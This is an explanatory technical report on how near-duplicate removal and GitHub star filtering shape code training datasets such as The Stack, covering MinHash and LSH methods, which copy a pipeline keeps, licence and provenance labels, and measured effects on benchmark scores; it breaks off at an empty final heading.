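# Deduplication and star filtering in code training data: effects on benchmarks, memorisation, licensing and provenance

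## What are near-duplicates, repository stars, licences and provenance?

A code model is a language model that writes and completes computer programs. Its training corpus is a collection of source files, sometimes billions of them. Developers collect most of these files from GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work. Programmers often copy from one another, so the corpus contains several copies of many files. Deduplication reduces the number of copies. Some developers also use star filtering, keeping only files from projects that at least a set number of GitHub users have bookmarked. Both steps affect which copy of a file a model learns from, and two copies can have different names and legal terms attached.

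### From repositories to a corpus

GitHub organises code in repositories. A repository is a project's folder of files together with its history, which programmers record using a program called Git. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has a date and an author. Git also computes a hash for every version of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint that depends only on the file's content, so two files with the same bytes get the same hash even if their names differ.

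In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in detail how they turned repositories into the first version of an open dataset of source code, also called The Stack. They took 220.92 million repository names for the years 2015 to early 2022 from GH Archive, a public log of events on GitHub. Downloading took a couple of months and succeeded for 137.36 million of the repositories; owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The team left out binary files, such as images, and most files larger than 1 MB, and used Git's hashes to store each distinct file once. They then looked for licences and near-duplicates.

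A corpus of this kind is a snapshot that contains one version of each repository. Some newer corpora include each repository's full history, and much of their repetition occurs within individual projects. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, sampled 306 active repositories and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. In a snapshot, the repetition comes mostly from copying between repositories, which programmers do in several ways.

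One way to duplicate code is to copy a whole repository. A fork is such a copy under another user's account, often made so that the user can alter the code and offer the changes back. Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus (2020), in *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication*, point out that a single click makes a fork, but two Git commands also produce a copy. GitHub does not label the second kind as a fork. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, therefore group repositories by the commits they share, which catches the unlabelled copies too.

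Programmers also copy libraries, the ready-made packages of code their programs rely on, into their projects' repositories. These copies are called vendored libraries, and they save the program from having to fetch the code from elsewhere. JavaScript's package manager puts libraries in a folder named `node_modules`, which developers are supposed to leave out of the repository. According to a blog summary of *DéjàVu* (2017), a large study of copying on GitHub, only 6% of JavaScript projects included the folder, yet it accounted for almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Programmers sometimes also copy a single useful file from someone else's project.

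A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user gives a repository. The count is public, and Jahanshahi and colleagues treat it as a form of social endorsement. Star counts are a rough guide to quality. In *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, Máj (2023) examined the thousand most-starred projects in Java and in Python and judged at least 17% of them uninteresting for the study of software because they were toy projects, large archives without real development, or not software. Users rarely remove stars, so a project can keep its rank for years after work on it has stopped. Stars also apply to the whole repository, so when a famous project includes a copy of an obscure library, the library's files are associated with the famous project's star count.

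### Exact duplicates and near-duplicates

Suppose that a repository contains a file with these four lines:

```python
# License: GPL
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

If another repository holds the same four lines, byte for byte, the two files are exact duplicates. Their hashes match, and a computer can find such pairs among billions of files by sorting the hashes.

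Now suppose that whoever copied the file changed the first line to `# License: MIT`. The hashes no longer match, so a search for exact duplicates treats the files as unrelated, even though the program is the same. Between them the two files use ten distinct words, counting `GPL` and `MIT`, and share eight, an overlap of 80%. A near-duplicate is a file that overlaps with another above a set threshold without being identical to it. These two files are near-duplicates at a threshold of 70% but not at 85%. No threshold is inherently correct, and real systems use more refined measures of overlap than word counts.

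Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication*, uses a looser definition: a large snippet that appears several times with no or small differences. Small differences can matter. In the example, the only word that changed is the one that indicates what the law allows, and in a file of several hundred lines that change would barely affect the overlap. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, cite earlier work that found files whose licence had been changed after copying, sometimes by the original author and sometimes by the person who copied them. The change is likely to be a violation only if the person who copied the file made it.

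When a deduplication program finds a group of near-duplicates, called a duplicate cluster, it uses a keep rule to choose which member stays in the corpus.

### How common copying is

The classic measurement of code duplication is *DéjàVu* (2017), by Cristina Lopes and seven colleagues, one of whom, Máj, reprints it in full. Of the 428 million files in 4.5 million non-fork GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, only 85 million were distinct. The abstract gives the share of clones as 70%, but these counts imply 80%. In Java, 60% of files were distinct, compared with only 6% in JavaScript, largely because of `node_modules`. Depending on the language, 9% to 31% of projects had at least 80% of their files duplicated elsewhere.

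Code selected by stars still needs to be deduplicated. Among the most-starred projects, exact duplicates made up 9% of Java files, 28% of Python files, 41% of C and C++ files and 44% of JavaScript files.

Jahanshahi and colleagues later measured copying in World of Code, a research collection that approximates the whole of open-source software, after merging forks so that each project counted once. They found 15.7 billion distinct file versions and 23.9 billion instances of copying. If each version's first appearance is counted along with its copies, copies make up about 60% of the total, which is not far from the older result. Only 6.9% of the versions had ever appeared in a second project, but this figure counts each version once, however often people copied it, and includes every superseded version in every project's history. The versions that people did copy were copied about 22 times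 each on average. Four projects in five contained at least one file from another project. These figures cover exact copies only, so the true extent of copying is larger.

To build The Stack v1, a code training corpus, Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion, or about one in ten, were distinct. In the permissively licensed part of the dataset, 38.6% of the files left after removing exact duplicates were near-duplicates of others, and they took up more than half of the volume.

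### Permissive, copyleft and no licence

Copyright protects code automatically. A licence is the owner's permission for others to use the code on stated conditions.

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, allows almost any reuse, including in closed-source commercial products, if the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also allows reuse, but anyone who distributes a derivative work must release it on the same terms, so a company that ships GPL code in a closed-source product breaks the licence. The LGPL, a "weak" copyleft licence, lets closed-source programs link to a library as long as the library itself stays open.

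When code has no licence, its author keeps all rights, though many programmers take its public presence on GitHub as an invitation to use it. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, divide open-source licences into permissive and copyleft, and treat everything non-permissive as copyleft. This division overlooks intermediate kinds of licence and leaves out unlicensed code, the most common case on GitHub. Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence for about 82% of the repositories they downloaded. MIT, the most frequent licence, accounted for 9.6%, and Apache-2.0 for 2.7%. In their 2026 study, Jahanshahi and colleagues put the unlicensed share at 46%, in a sample of more than half a million projects. They sampled from groups defined by size, activity and age, which gave large and long-lived projects more weight than their numbers would,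 and this probably explains much of the gap.

### Where a licence is stated

An owner can state a licence in three places:

- **A licence file.** This is a text file, typically named `LICENSE` or `COPYING`, in the repository's top folder. A subfolder can have its own.
- **A file header.** This is a comment at the top of a source file, like the first line of the example above.
- **Repository metadata.** GitHub lets an owner select a licence through its web interface and records the choice as a property of the repository.

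A repository's GitHub metadata, top-level licence file and file headers can indicate different licences. For example, a project's owner may select MIT on GitHub and put the MIT text in the top folder, while a vendored library two levels down has GPL headers in its files. Someone who checks only the metadata or the top folder will wrongly conclude that the whole repository is permissively licensed. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study of GitHub projects in which the top-level licence did not fully reflect the licences inside for about half of the projects. Licences also change over a project's life, so an old copy may carry different terms from the current original.

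A file's licence label depends partly on where corpus builders look for licence information. Kocetkov and colleagues had licence metadata for 26.4 million repositories and ran an automatic detector over the other 110.9 million. For *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, uses software that scans files whose names suggest legal content, such as `LICENSE`, `NOTICE` or `README`. According to a companion page to the dataset's documentation, the software applies any licence it finds to all files in the same folder and below. It does not check for notices in the headers of ordinary source files. In the example of the vendored library, the GPL files would therefore count as permissive unless the library's folder also contained a licence file.

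Even a correctly detected licence can be misclassified. After finishing their experiments, Kocetkov and colleagues learned that they had counted several weak copyleft licences, including the LGPL, as permissive. They removed the affected files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python data.

### Provenance and licence status

Provenance is the record of where a file was first published, by whom, and how it reached the corpus. Licence status is what others are allowed to do with the file. Either can be known without the other. A student's homework in a repository with one contributor and no licence has a clear provenance, but nobody has permission to reuse it. A helper file that appears in four hundred repositories with an MIT notice but no author's name has a clear licence, but its origin may be impossible to recover. The MIT licence requires users to preserve a copyright notice, but without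 a name the notice doesn't credit anyone.

Copying usually leaves no trace in the new repository. Jahanshahi and colleagues examined 57,341 pairs of projects in which one had taken at least ten files from the other on doubtful licence terms. In only 2.43% of pairs, the borrowing project also declared a dependency on the other, meaning that its code named the other project as an outside package. To find origins at scale, researchers using World of Code compare commit dates across projects and treat the project with the earliest commit of a file as its source.

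The Stack v3 has no such histories. Hugging Face records each file's repository, exact commit and detected licences as its provenance. The repository and commit show where the crawler found the file, which may not be where its author published it. A separate licence label has two values, permissive and no licence, because Hugging Face excluded files with any other detected status. The dataset therefore excludes copyleft code, whose authors permit reuse on conditions, but includes unlicensed code, which *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release, describes as granting no public rights of reuse.

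### The three versions of The Stack

BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, produced the first two versions of The Stack, and Hugging Face's code team produced the third. The table gives sizes for the full collection and for the subset prepared for training. Hugging Face measures the subset in tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

| Version | Year | Source | Full size | Training subset |
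|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2022 | Repositories downloaded from GitHub | 6.4 TB | about 200 billion tokens |
| v2 | 2024 | Software Heritage, a public archive of source code | 67.5 TB | about 550 billion tokens |
| v3 | 2026 | Direct crawl of GitHub, completed in August 2025 | 113.7 TB | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

Older texts often give the size of v1 as 3 TB, which was the size of its first release, in 30 programming languages. A later release extended it to 358 languages. For v3, the crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, and where several files were near-identical, the training subset includes the one from the repository with the most stars.

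How much do deduplication and favouring starred repositories improve a code model's scores on programming tests and reduce its tendency to reproduce training files word for word? Do these steps also hide a file's origin and licence, or change what the model learns about either?

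## How does near-duplicate removal work, and which copy does it keep?

For each version of The Stack, the developers merged exact duplicates, estimated how much the remaining files overlapped, grouped the files that overlapped enough, and kept one file from each group. Comparing every pair of files would be difficult, since a collection of 42 million Java files contains about 880 trillion pairs. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a report on one of BigCode's early models, describes software that removed near-duplicates from a collection of that size in about ten hours, or in under 40 minutes with a distributed version. The software reduces each file to a short list of numbers and compares only files whose lists partly match.

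### Exact duplicates

A hash is enough to identify exact duplicates. As with v1, Hugging Face stored each distinct file in The Stack v3 once, with a list of all the repositories that contain it. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, also used hashes to find duplicate repositories. The Software Heritage archive hashes each folder's contents, so two repositories with identical files have the same hash, and the team could drop the second.

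Ben Allal and colleagues list seven earlier code models, and the developers of five of them removed only exact matches. Some loosened the test slightly. AlphaCode's developers, for example, ignored spaces and line breaks, which catches a re-indented copy but not one with a renamed variable.

### Measuring overlap

To compare files that are not identical, the software splits each file into tokens, which here are roughly whole words or numbers, not the word fragments that a model reads. It then lists every run of five consecutive tokens, called a shingle or 5-gram. The four-line `mean` program from the previous section has twelve tokens and therefore eight shingles. The first is `License GPL def mean values`. In the copy that says `MIT`, two of the eight shingles are different and six are the same.

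The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles that two files share divided by the number of distinct shingles in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the two `mean` files this is 6/10, or 0.6, compared with 0.8 when counting single words. A 5-gram score is usually lower than a single-word score for the same pair because changing one word can alter up to five shingles. The Stack v3 uses a threshold of 0.7, so both versions of this short program would stay in the corpus. If the file had 300 words and no repeated shingles, the same edit would leave 294 of 298 shingles in common, a similarity of 0.99, and only one version would stay.

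Shingles also preserve some of the order of the code. Two Java classes that use the same library may contain nearly the same words but do different things, and comparing single words cannot tell them apart. Files with fewer than five tokens have no shingles, and Hugging Face left them out of the near-duplicate search.

Jaccard similarity compares whole files, so it detects copied passages poorly. If a programmer pastes a file of 200 shingles into a larger one, which then has 1,000, the similarity is only 0.2, although the second file contains all of the first. Chopra measured the duplication left after near-duplicate removal in the current code of 306 repositories. In the median repository, 4.5% of the source code was still in passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in the repository's other files.

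### MinHash signatures

A long file can have thousands of shingles, which makes comparing even two files slow. MinHash replaces each file's shingles with a fixed number of values. To get each value, the software applies a hash function that gives every shingle an effectively random number, then records only the file's smallest number.

The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each distinct shingle found in either file is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the files' smallest numbers match exactly when both files contain that shingle. The two `mean` files share six of ten shingles, so their smallest numbers match with probability 0.6.

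A single match or mismatch gives little information, so the software repeats the procedure with many different hash functions. BigCode and Hugging Face used 256, which the documentation calls permutations. The 256 minima form the file's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the files' similarity. The standard error of this estimate is √(s(1 − s)/256), where s is the true similarity, which is about 0.03 when s is 0.7. The method works on any text, and OpenAI used it to prepare the data for GPT-3, according to the Made of Bugs blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash*.

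### Finding candidate pairs

Signatures make each comparison fast, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) reduces the number of pairs to compare. LSH splits each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two files that match on every number in at least one band go into the same bucket and become a candidate pair.

If the files' similarity is s, one number matches with probability s and a whole band with probability s^r. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the two files become a candidate pair is

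$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With 25 bands of 10 numbers, which use 250 of the 256 minima, the formula gives these values:

| Similarity of the two files | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | 0.996 |

The chance that the software finds a pair rises steeply around a similarity of 0.7, so it ignores most dissimilar pairs and finds almost all very similar ones. It misses about half of the pairs exactly at the threshold.

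The numbers of bands and rows determine where this rise occurs. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a code dataset built from about 192 million GitHub repositories, used 17 bands of 15 rows. If one matching band were enough, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 would have an 8% chance of becoming a candidate, and a pair at 0.85 would have a 79% chance. *UltraData-Code* set the required number of matching bands for each type of file, and the chances are lower where it required more than one.

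Many pipelines then check the candidates. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) measured the Jaccard similarity of every pair in a bucket and counted a pair as duplicates only at 0.7 or above. This check removes false matches but cannot recover duplicates that LSH missed.

### How chaining joins unlike files

The Stack v3's pipeline links each pair of files that passes the check and treats every connected component as a duplicate cluster. In a connected component, a path of links joins any file to any other. Two files in the same cluster can therefore have little in common, even when each link between them joins true near-duplicates.

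Suppose file A has 100 shingles. B is a copy of A with 15 of them replaced, C is a copy of B with another 15 of the original shingles replaced, and D and E continue the series. Each file shares 85 shingles with the next, a similarity of 85/115, or 0.74. All four adjacent pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, so the five files form one cluster. But A's similarity to C is 0.54, to D 0.38, and to E 0.25. If deduplication keeps E, most of A's code disappears from the corpus.

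This drift is limited in short chains because Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. At a threshold of 0.7, two files joined through one other file have a similarity of at least 0.4, and two files joined through two others have a similarity of at least 0.1. With three or more files between them, they may share nothing. At a threshold of 0.85, the similarity is still at least 0.1 with five files in between, so lowering the threshold makes chaining considerably worse.

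Chaining can also recover pairs that LSH misses. If LSH misses the pair A and C but finds A and B as well as B and C, all three files still end up in the same cluster. Another option is to clean up the links before forming clusters, as Spinellis and colleagues did when they grouped whole repositories.

Large clusters can form without anyone having copied a file. The largest cluster in Chopra's sample consisted of classes that a program had generated from a template. Being in the same cluster is evidence that files look alike or are connected by a series of similar files, but not that they have a common author.

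Tu and colleagues kept about half of each cluster instead of one file. This limits the damage from chaining, since three of the five files in the example would survive, but it also leaves 200 copies of a file that appears 400 times. This step reduced the dataset from about 6.6 billion files to 3.98 billion. Since they removed at most half of any cluster, at least about four-fifths of the files must have been in clusters.

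### From single words at 0.85 to 5-grams at 0.7

For The Stack v1, Kocetkov and colleagues compared single tokens and used a threshold of 0.85. They took most of their settings from an earlier project, CodeParrot. Ben Allal and colleagues then tested alternatives on 200,000 Python files by comparing the clusters the software found with the files' actual Jaccard similarities.

When the team compared files by single tokens with a similarity threshold of 0.85, around 20% of the matches were false. Longer shingles (sequences of tokens) reduced the false positives but made the software miss more true pairs. The team also found real duplicates at similarities as low as 0.65. They settled on 5-grams with a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16% to 20% of files. Most of the additional misses were among less similar files. Among files with a similarity above 0.85, the share missed fell from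 35% to 24%.

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the v1 pipeline recalculated similarities inside each cluster to remove false matches, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the deleted files were removed by mistake. Most of these errors should have added computing time rather than removed files. Ben Allal and colleagues counted a match as false if its calculated similarity fell below the threshold, and did not ask programmers whether the files were copies.

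The 0.85 threshold applies to single words and the 0.7 threshold to 5-grams, so the lower number isn't necessarily looser. The `mean` files score 0.8 in single words and 0.6 in 5-grams, so they miss the first threshold by 0.05 and the second by 0.1. For lack of time, the team ran the new 5-gram settings on data already deduplicated with the old ones. The further reduction shows what this second pass removed, and the 5-gram settings alone might have left a different set of files.

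BigCode kept 5-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.7 for its next model, StarCoder, and for The Stack v2. Chopra ran BigCode's two near-duplicate removal programs on 1.28 GB of current code from 31 repositories. The local script removed 16.5% of the data and the larger-scale job used for v2 removed 15.6%, so the choice of program made little difference to the amount removed.

### What changed in The Stack v3

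Hugging Face kept the 256 hash functions, the 5-grams and the 0.7 threshold for v3 but compared files across all programming languages at once. For v2, the developers had deduplicated each language separately, so two near-identical header files could both survive if the software labelled one as C and the other as C++. Tu and colleagues divided their data more finely, by 160 file extensions and special filenames, so their software never compared copies with different extensions.

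The v3 pipeline also checks every proposed pair before it forms clusters. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes what it checks as an estimated overlap. If the estimate comes from the signatures, it has the sampling error of about 0.03 described above, and a pair with a true similarity of 0.68 will sometimes pass. The check applies to individual links, so it doesn't prevent chaining, and A, B, C, D and E would all pass it.

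While building this pipeline, the team found that a bug had removed more files from v2 than intended. The article does not give the number of lost files. Some of the growth in the training subset from v2 to v3 may therefore be files that v2 should have contained. A model trained on the deduplicated v2 was also trained on less distinct code than its developers planned, so its results are an imperfect measure of the effect of removing near-duplicates alone.

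### Which copy stays

Different keep rules can select different files from the same cluster. Consider three near-identical copies of a file:

- **The library's own repository** has 40 stars and an MIT licence. Its owner created it in 2014 and last changed the file in 2023.
- **A famous application** has 30,000 stars and no detected licence. Its owner created it in 2018 and last changed the file in 2024.
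- **A tutorial** has no stars and an MIT licence. Its owner created it in 2025 and added the file that year.

The table shows which copies would remain under five rules, assuming that v2's ranking places permissive licences above none.

| Pipeline or rule | How it selects a file | Copy kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| BigCode's local script | First in the input | Depends on the order of the files |
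| The Stack v2, optional ranking | Licence, then stars, forks and latest revision | Library |
| The Stack v3 | Stars, then forks, permissive licence and earliest repository creation | Application |
| UltraData-Code | Best half by stars, then repository creation time and length | Application and library |
| Keep-newest | Latest version | Tutorial |

In the rankings, each criterion matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. For example, v3 keeps a copy with one star over an unstarred copy, whatever their licences or dates. The later criteria still decide many cases because unstarred code is common. In the Python, Java and JavaScript data that Ben Allal and colleagues used, more than 40% of files came from repositories without stars. If no copy has stars or forks, v3 keeps a permissively licensed one, and if a tie remains, it keeps the one from the oldest repository.

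BigCode's local script has no such criteria and keeps whichever member of each cluster comes first in its input. Whoever sorts the files therefore decides which copies are kept, perhaps without realising it. Chopra reports that datatrove, Hugging Face's data-processing library, also keeps an arbitrary member. With either tool, two teams that start from the same files and use the same threshold can produce corpora of similar size containing different copies.

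The v1 dataset already used stars to label files, with a field that names the most-starred repository containing each file and that repository's licences. The field covers only exact copies of the surviving file, so it does not name a more popular repository whose near-identical version was dropped. The optional ranking in v2 put the licence first and stars second. In v3, Hugging Face put stars first and moved the licence to third, which can change the licence label attached to the surviving text.

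The v3 rule also affects how complete each repository is in the training subset. Hugging Face groups the remaining files by repository so that a model can learn how a project's files fit together. In the example, the application keeps its copy of the library file, but the library's own repository is missing it. The full v3 corpus retains every copy and numbers each near-duplicate cluster, so other developers can use a different rule to choose which copies to keep without having to find the near-duplicates again.

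Later filters can still remove the file that deduplication keeps. Hugging Face said in an online discussion that v2's pipeline removed near-duplicates first and applied most other filters afterwards. One of those filters drops any file with the words "automatically generated" in its first five lines. If the file kept from a cluster has those words there and a discarded near-duplicate does not, the corpus loses both. Tu and colleagues avoided this loss by applying their quality filters before removing near-duplicates.

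### Old versions in file histories

Chopra used repositories' full histories to test the local script's rule for which copy to keep. In these histories, the members of a cluster are mostly successive versions of one file. Chopra registered the sampling plan in advance and drew 306 repositories at random, up to 40 for each of eight programming languages, from 122,189 on GitHub with at least 10 stars, at least 200 commits, a permissive licence and recent activity. Chopra also chose 25 mature projects by hand, and ran the script unchanged on every version of every text file in the 306 repositories and in ten of the mature projects.

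| Measurement | Typical repository | Mature repository |
|---|---|---|
| Size of history, relative to current code | 19 times | 89 times |
| Size after near-duplicate removal at 0.7 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Size after near-duplicate removal at 0.85 | 3.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Size after near-duplicate removal at 0.9 | 4.4 times | 5.8 times |
| Files whose current version survives, script's rule | 52% | 40% |
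| Files whose current version survives, keep-newest | 94% | 94% |

Repository histories are repetitive because most edits are small. In the median repository of the sample, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file was new to the repository, and in the mature group only 1.9%. Exact deduplication removes almost nothing because each edit gives the file a new hash. Near-duplicate removal at a threshold of 0.7 left only 11% of the sample's history and 2% of the mature group's.

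The weakness is the choice of which copy to keep. Chopra sorted the versions by hash before running the script, so their order was unrelated to their age. For about half of the files, the script then kept an older version or a similar file from elsewhere in the repository. The 40% and 52% figures come from that ordering, and a pipeline that read the newest versions first would do much better. Keeping the newest version in each cluster increased the remaining data only from 2.0 to 2.1 times the size of the current code in the sample, and from 2.0 to 2.2 times in the mature group. This still lost some current versions, probably because two current files can be near-duplicates of each other.

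Chopra did not train any models, so how much training on old versions harms a model is unknown. The argument for keeping the newest copy is that recent code contains later bug fixes and matches the current interfaces of the libraries it uses. Those fixes can include answers to benchmark problems, and developers then have to remove these answers separately. Keeping only the newest copy is also unsuitable for datasets used to teach a model how programmers edit code, since these need the successive versions.

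The Stack v3 holds one snapshot of each repository, so the percentages from full histories do not apply to it. The same kind of error can still occur between repositories. If a popular application includes a 2019 copy of a library and the library's own repository has fewer stars, v3's training subset keeps the 2019 copy and drops the current version whenever the two fall into one cluster. Hugging Face's metadata includes a modification time for each file, so a developer could rank the files in each cluster by date, but according to the documentation, these times are only as accurate as GitHub's records.

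## How much does removing near-duplicates raise benchmark scores?

In 2022, removing near-duplicates raised a small code model's scores on two Python benchmarks by almost ten percentage points. These scores counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. A stricter second pass added much less. In some experiments on web text, removing more duplicates made no difference or lowered scores.

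### The 2022 experiment on The Stack

Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on several versions of The Stack's Python files. After removing exact duplicates from every version, they compared models trained with and without near-duplicates, both for permissively licensed files and for files under any licence or none. An experiment that changes one step of a pipeline and compares the resulting models is called an ablation.

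The team used two benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with the opening lines of a Python function and a description of what it should do. MBPP's test set has 500 short programming problems. The models wrote 200 programs for each problem, and the team ran each program against the problem's tests. The score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes. If c of the 200 programs pass, the estimate for that problem is

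$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}$$

A problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts counts as 0.5 towards pass@100 but only 0.005 towards pass@1. The table gives the averages of these scores over all problems, in percent.

| Python training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, with near-duplicates | 10.99 | 27.21 | 11.60 | 44.99 |
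| Permissive, without near-duplicates | 13.94 | 37.00 | 15.94 | 54.69 |
| All licences, with near-duplicates | 13.11 | 36.67 | 17.41 | 53.59 |
| All licences, without near-duplicates | 16.60 | 44.00 | 22.99 | 61.00 |

The gain of almost ten points on permissive code is for pass@100. At pass@1, which is closer to how programmers use a model, the gains were 3.0 points on HumanEval and 4.3 on MBPP. Removing near-duplicates also made up for leaving out code under other licences. At pass@100, the model trained on deduplicated permissive files scored slightly higher than the one trained on the full collection with near-duplicates, even though the full collection was almost four times the size of the permissive set before deduplication.

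Some of the training files contained benchmark problems, which could have inflated the scores. The team found HumanEval prompts in 336 of the permissive files, and 292 of these remained after near-duplicate removal. Each model processed 235.9 billion tokens, more than either version of the permissive data contains, so training repeated files. Near-duplicate removal had cut the data from 191 GB to 80 GB, so the model trained on the smaller version processed each file, including the 292 contaminated ones, roughly twice as often.

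Contamination explains little of the gain, however. When the team removed the 292 files and trained again, the model scored 36.01% on HumanEval at pass@100, still 8.8 points above the model trained with near-duplicates. The MBPP score rose by about as much, even though the permissive files contained no MBPP prompts. The search covered only exact copies of the prompts, so reworded problems may have remained in both versions. Kocetkov and colleagues suggested that contamination mattered little because small models are unlikely to memorise their training data, though this may not hold for larger models.

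### Smaller gains from a stricter pass

Ben Allal and colleagues tested their second pass, with the stricter 5-gram settings, on models with 1.1 billion parameters. They had already removed files containing benchmark problems from the Python, Java and JavaScript data. The second pass reduced this data from 268 GB to about 216 GB. Across the versions of the benchmarks in these three languages, scores rose by 1 to 3 points on HumanEval and 1 to 4 on MBPP.

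When the model had to fill in a missing line of a program, the share of lines it reproduced exactly rose from 64% to 66% in Java and from 42% to 45% in Python, but fell from 61% to 57% in JavaScript. This test is stricter than running the program, because it counts a line as wrong if it does the same job with different code. A smaller overall gain is unsurprising, since the first pass had already removed more than half of the permissively licensed data.

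Developers also disagree about whether to deduplicate by file or by repository. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), a report on a family of code models, describes joining each repository's code into one long document before looking for near-duplicates, to avoid the gaps that removing individual files could leave in a project. *OpenCoder* (2024), a report on an open code model, compares the two approaches on 485 million Python files, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Repository-level deduplication kept almost three times as many tokens, but file-level deduplication gave much better results on HumanEval and MBPP.

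About 68 billion tokens, or 68% of what the repository-level method kept, were duplicates that a file-level pass could still remove. Some 52 billion tokens were in files that exactly matched another file. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much leaving exact copies in the corpus lowers scores. HumanEval and MBPP also consist of single-function problems, so their scores would reflect little of the benefit of complete repositories.

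### Why copies waste training

The usual explanation is that a model uses less compute on repeated text and more on a broad mix of files. In the 2022 experiment, deduplication spread repetition more evenly across files but did not end it, since the model trained on each remaining file more often. Before deduplication, a file with 400 near-copies had about 400 times the influence of a file with none. Afterwards, each counted once, and rarer files made up a larger share of the training.

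In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the harm from uneven repetition. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of documents repeated a set number of times. Because the 10% share was fixed, more repeats meant a smaller pool.

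The models' error on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of replays. The worst case was about 155 replays of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest model, and about 1,400 replays of 50,000 tokens for the smallest. A few replays of a large pool do little harm because no document has much extra influence. A tiny pool is easy to memorise, even after thousands of replays. In between, the repeated documents have more influence, but the pool is too large to memorise easily. The same pattern appeared in a simple linear regression, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the design of language models.

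Across the runs, the worst cases of repetition raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. But loss falls so slowly with additional compute that the largest model did no better than a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. Repetition in a tenth of the data therefore wasted about a third of the training compute. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a curve fitted to six training runs.

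The most damaging number of replays was almost inversely proportional to model size. Extending the fitted trend to a model with seven billion parameters gives about eight replays, fewer than the average of 22 copies that Jahanshahi and colleagues found for file versions copied at least once. This is a long extrapolation, and the formula breaks down above about 60 billion parameters, where it gives less than one replay. The experiment also used exact copies of web pages, while the near-duplicates in code corpora differ slightly from one another.

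Repetition can help when developers choose what to repeat. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a fixed set of high-quality code one to seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with web text that appeared once. The set equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the budget before repetition. Loss on unseen code was lowest after four to five repetitions. The best number was five to six for mathematics and three to four for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number rose slightly with model size if the training budget grew in proportion.

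In that experiment, the repeated code took the place of web text. When Li and colleagues kept the total share of code constant, replacing new code with repeats increased the loss. Repeating a good collection is therefore useful when no more code of that quality is available, but new code is better. Copying on GitHub also repeats files very unevenly, and the most-copied files are not necessarily those a developer would choose to repeat.

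### Duplicates in meaning

Near-duplicate removal compares wording, so it misses texts that say the same thing in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether such texts also act as repeats in training. They translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German. For each original and translation, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as the language, but in stronger models a document and its translation had more similar gradients than two unrelated documents did.

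The same corpus can therefore contain less useful variety for a stronger model. Suppose that n documents cover K meanings equally often, and let ρ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues estimate that the documents are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

For ten million documents with one million meanings, this gives about five million if ρ is 0.1 and 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5.

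Large corpora also contain more close matches than small samples suggest. The team converted about 190 million documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose steadily with sample size up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million.

In a separate training experiment, limiting the number of unique documents barely affected small models but did more harm as models got larger. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, too few to test semantic duplicates directly, so the experiment used exact repeats instead. That semantic duplicates harm large models is therefore a prediction. It may also apply to code, where a Python function and its Java translation do the same job but share few shingles, though these experiments used prose.

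### When removing more duplicates does not help

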